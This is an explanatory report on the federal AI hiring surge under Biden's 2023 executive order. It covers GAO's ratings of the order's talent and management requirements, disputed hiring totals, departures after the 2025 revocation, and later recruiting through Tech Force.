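| Identify priority areas, types of talent and faster hiring routes | 14 December 2023 | The Office of Science and Technology Policy and OMB named three priority areas, listed the skills needed and picked existing talent programmes as the faster routes | Priority categories agreed by 12 December 2023 |
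| Convene the task force | 14 December 2023 | First meeting | 17 November 2023 |
| Develop recruitment plans and start on them | 14 December 2023 | Initial plans, and a web page for AI job applicants | Web page: October 2023; plans: no date given |
| Review the need for looser hiring and workplace rules | 29 December 2023 | OPM's statement that it did the review, and a memo granting direct hire authority | Memo: 29 December 2023 |
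| Consider excepted service appointments | 29 December 2023 | The same memo, which authorised them | 29 December 2023 |
| Coordinate a pooled hiring action | 28 January 2024 | A joint advertisement for data scientists | January 2024 |
| Issue guidance on pay flexibilities | 27 February 2024 | OPM memo | 27 February 2024 |

OPM's two memos are the firmest evidence of completion, and OPM issued each on the day it was due. The December memo let agencies use direct hire authority for AI work in four occupational series at General Schedule grades 9 to 15: IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts. The authority was to last until the end of 2028 unless OPM withdrew it sooner.

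The excepted service appointments were less useful for recruiting AI specialists. Government Executive (2024) reported that agencies could use them only for temporary jobs supporting the order, such as studying workforce needs or bringing new AI staff on board, and not for technical AI positions. It reported a maximum term of two years, while the task force later said four.

The pay memo mostly explained existing options, including recruitment bonuses, student loan repayment and higher starting salaries for unusually well-qualified people, and provided no new funding. The task force acknowledged that the government could not match private-sector salaries for technical jobs, and OPM asked Congress to raise several of the limits.

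GAO gave less evidence for two other requirements. The order asked for an "evidence-based review" of hiring rules, but GAO did not describe OPM's evidence or conclusions. GAO also did not describe the contents of the recruitment plans. Its main example was the web page, which opened about six weeks before the plans were due.

The pooled hiring action came closest of the seven to actual recruitment. Ten experts from nine agencies identified the skills a data scientist needed, and OPM advertised the job. Agencies could then hire from a shared list of approved candidates instead of each running its own competition. GAO did not say how many people agencies hired this way.

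### What counted as complete

The other six requirements concerned the management of AI. The order itself established the White House AI Council, so that requirement was complete when Biden signed it. OMB convened a council of agencies' chief AI officers in December 2023 and issued its main AI guidance on 28 March 2024, again on the day of the deadline.

A fourth requirement was for the Technology Modernization Board, which recommends IT projects for central funding, to "consider" giving AI projects priority. Officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023. Considering the idea was enough to meet the requirement, as it was for OPM with the excepted service appointments. Both bodies did more than was required. OPM authorised the appointments, and the funding programme invited AI proposals, which six agencies had submitted by June 2024.

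OMB also had to issue yearly instructions for agencies to inventory their AI uses. OMB had issued one set in early 2023, months before the order, and its update was still a draft when GAO rated the requirement fully implemented.

The last of the six was five months late. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, had until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing new technologies in security reviews of cloud services, but issued it on 27 June. GAO rated the requirements as they stood at the end of June, so it still rated this one complete.

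FedScoop's *Agencies have cleared AI executive order's talent benchmarks, GAO says* (2024) has an accurate headline but wrongly says that agencies met all 13 requirements by the March deadline, even though it later gives the framework's June release date. The mistake is easy to make from GAO's own summary page, which gives the March deadline and then says that agencies fully carried out the requirements, without mentioning that one was late.

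The late framework also casts doubt on an earlier White House claim. Government Executive's *Agencies have met all AI mandates for management and talent, watchdog says* noted that the White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had met every requirement due within 90 days. Those requirements included the cloud framework, which GSA had not yet issued in final form, though the White House may have been counting a draft.

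GAO made no recommendations because it found all 13 requirements it audited complete. It still tracks unfinished work from its two December 2023 reviews, but the September 2024 review gave it no similar reason to return to the hiring drive. GAO said the recruitment plans were "likely to increase AI expertise in high-priority areas quickly and more efficiently", but it never reported whether they had.

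Stanford HAI (2024), which tracked the order's implementation using public information, concluded in February 2024 that the government was moving swiftly and being more open than it had been about earlier AI orders. That supports GAO's general picture of an administration that took its deadlines seriously. However, Stanford HAI last updated its tracker's status entries on 18 June 2024, so its coverage ended at about the same point as GAO's. Both tracked the completion of tasks rather than the number of people hired.

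### The hiring totals

Officials told GAO that by February 2024 the web page had directed about 2,300 applications to four talent programmes. GAO also repeated OMB's statements that agencies had hired more than 150 people into "AI and AI-enabling roles" since the order, and that in April the government was on track to hire 94 more by the summer.

GAO attributed these hiring totals to officials and did not describe checking them, though elsewhere in the review it said it had verified a list of priority activities in July 2024. GAO did not need to verify the totals for its ratings, because no requirement specified a number of hires.

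According to the task force's April report, agencies reported hiring more than 150 people directly between 30 October 2023 and 31 March 2024. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme hired 21 more and the US Digital Service hired one, making at least 172. The US Digital Corps, which recruits people early in their careers, had hired nobody yet but planned to take on 52 by the end of August.

The figure of 94 covers the three talent programmes and includes the 22 people they had already hired by the end of March, so only 72 more hires were still expected. GAO's phrase "94 additional professionals" is right only if it means additional to the 150 whom agencies had hired directly. The forecast period ended on 31 August, nine days before GAO published, but GAO did not say whether the hires had happened.

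The "AI and AI-enabling" category included lawyers, economists, civil rights specialists, programme managers and recruiters as well as data scientists and software engineers. The Innovation Fellows and Digital Corps expected to take on 86 people in this category in 2024, and the task force classed only 35 of them as AI-specific. Headlines omitted this distinction, as in Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). A government trying to manage AI does need lawyers and economists, but the totals are a poor guide to how many people could build or test an AI system.

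Sources also differ on the hiring target. In April 2024 the task force said that agencies planned more than 500 further hires between September 2024 and September 2025, which would have brought the total to about 750, including hires already made and those due by August. In July the White House announced that it had passed 200 hires. Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* described this as nearly halfway to a goal of 500 by the end of September 2025, but it was little more than a quarter of the total implied by the April plan. Government Executive, also in July, still described the 500 as additional hires.

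These targets did not include the Pentagon, which told the task force that it planned to hire more than 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal 2025. Four months earlier, GAO had found that the Pentagon could not identify the AI workers it already had, so it would have been hard to confirm that it had hired 9,000 more.

In November 2024 OPM announced that the surge had brought in "over 250 AI Practitioners" in the past year, roughly the number the task force had expected by the end of August. If the totals are comparable, the government added about 80 people in the seven months after March, compared with at least 172 in the first five months. It would have needed nearly 40 a month to make 500 more hires by September 2025. However, OPM did not define "practitioner" and may have been using a narrower definition.

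### How good was the result?

The administration could reasonably call the hiring surge a success. Federal hiring is slow, and the order gave most offices between 45 and 120 days to act. The task force reported that applications for AI and AI-enabling jobs doubled in early 2024 compared with the same months of the previous two years. OPM reported that a virtual job fair in October 2024 drew more than 2,000 registrations and had a waiting list of about 3,400 people.

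Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive in July 2024 that the hiring numbers were "quite impressive" given the shortage of AI talent and the competition from large companies and universities. Her firm sells services to the government, so she was not a neutral judge, though AI talent was in fact scarce.

Job advertisements provide the best outside evidence that agencies used the hiring permissions OPM gave them. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, counted 318 federal technical job listings that mentioned AI capabilities in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. About a third of the AI listings in its data used expedited hiring, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings. This fits the task force's statement that about 30 percent of AI job announcements after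 the order used direct hire authority.

The listings don't prove that the order caused the increase, since demand for AI staff was rising everywhere. A listing may also lead to several hires or none. The surge was small, with AI jobs making up only about 8 percent of the government's technical listings even in 2024.

The task force said that agencies were still over 350 AI professionals short of their current needs. In its survey of 161 employees at 36 agencies, more than half thought that their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. The sample was small, but the survey is one of the few attempts to compare hiring with need.

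### The revocation and the departures

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but that did not in itself dismiss anyone. Brookings found that Trump's OMB kept much of the structure around federal AI, including chief AI officers and the inventories of AI uses. OPM's direct hire authority may also have survived, because its end date did not depend on the order.

The recruits were more vulnerable to the staff cuts that began in February 2025 because agencies can dismiss new federal employees more easily during their probationary period. Many people hired after Biden's order were still on probation when the cuts began, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026).

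The administration also changed the talent programmes. It turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the home of Trump's efficiency initiative, as Lawfare notes. Slodysko and Tau (2025), in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*, reported that staff resigned together in February 2025, saying that Elon Musk's appointees lacked the necessary skills. The administration also closed 18F, a GSA office that built digital services for other agencies. The government lost technical staff in these events, but they don't show how many of those who left were surge hires.

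The most specific estimate of how many recruits remained comes from Bennett's April 2025 TIME article, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the government in early 2024, said she had helped hire about 250 AI experts and that about 10 percent of them, or roughly 25 people, remained. Several other former officials told Bennett that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits.

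Quirarte knew the recruits well, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration, before many of the dismissals, so her figure probably came from former colleagues rather than personnel records. The other officials' accounts make heavy losses likely, but the 10 percent figure is uncertain. In April 2026, Brookings wrote that it was still unclear how much of the newly hired talent the government had lost.

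None of GAO's three reviews counted the surge hires or checked who stayed. The September 2024 review came closest, but it relied on officials for its totals and ended months before the cuts. An auditor counting the hires now would first need the names behind those totals, because agencies did not all label AI jobs the same way.

Hiring also slowed. Brookings found 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its April 2026 study, about half the number of AI listings in 2024 alone.

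### Recruiting again

In April 2025, while agencies were losing the people hired under Biden, the Trump administration's Office of Management and Budget told them to recruit candidates with experience designing and running AI systems.

In December 2025 it announced the US Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in agencies for two years. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the government expected it to involve about 1,000 specialists. Robles reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026) that the programme had brought in about 500 engineers by 17 November 2026, about twice the number OPM claimed for the first year of Biden's surge. The comparison is rough because Tech Force also works on projects such as data modernisation, and the surge total included many people who were not engineers.

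OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has promoted job postings shared between agencies, websites for students and special programmes for technologists. The Biden administration used all of these methods, according to *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026).

In August 2026 OPM went further and told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans. It also set a goal that at least 33 percent of people hired from outside the government should be early in their careers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026), but the goal does not require any of them to be AI specialists.

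Brookings argues that short-term programmes like Tech Force are useful but cannot replace permanent staff. The first Tech Force recruits will finish their two-year terms from about the start of 2028, and agencies that have not created permanent AI jobs by then will have to recruit again.
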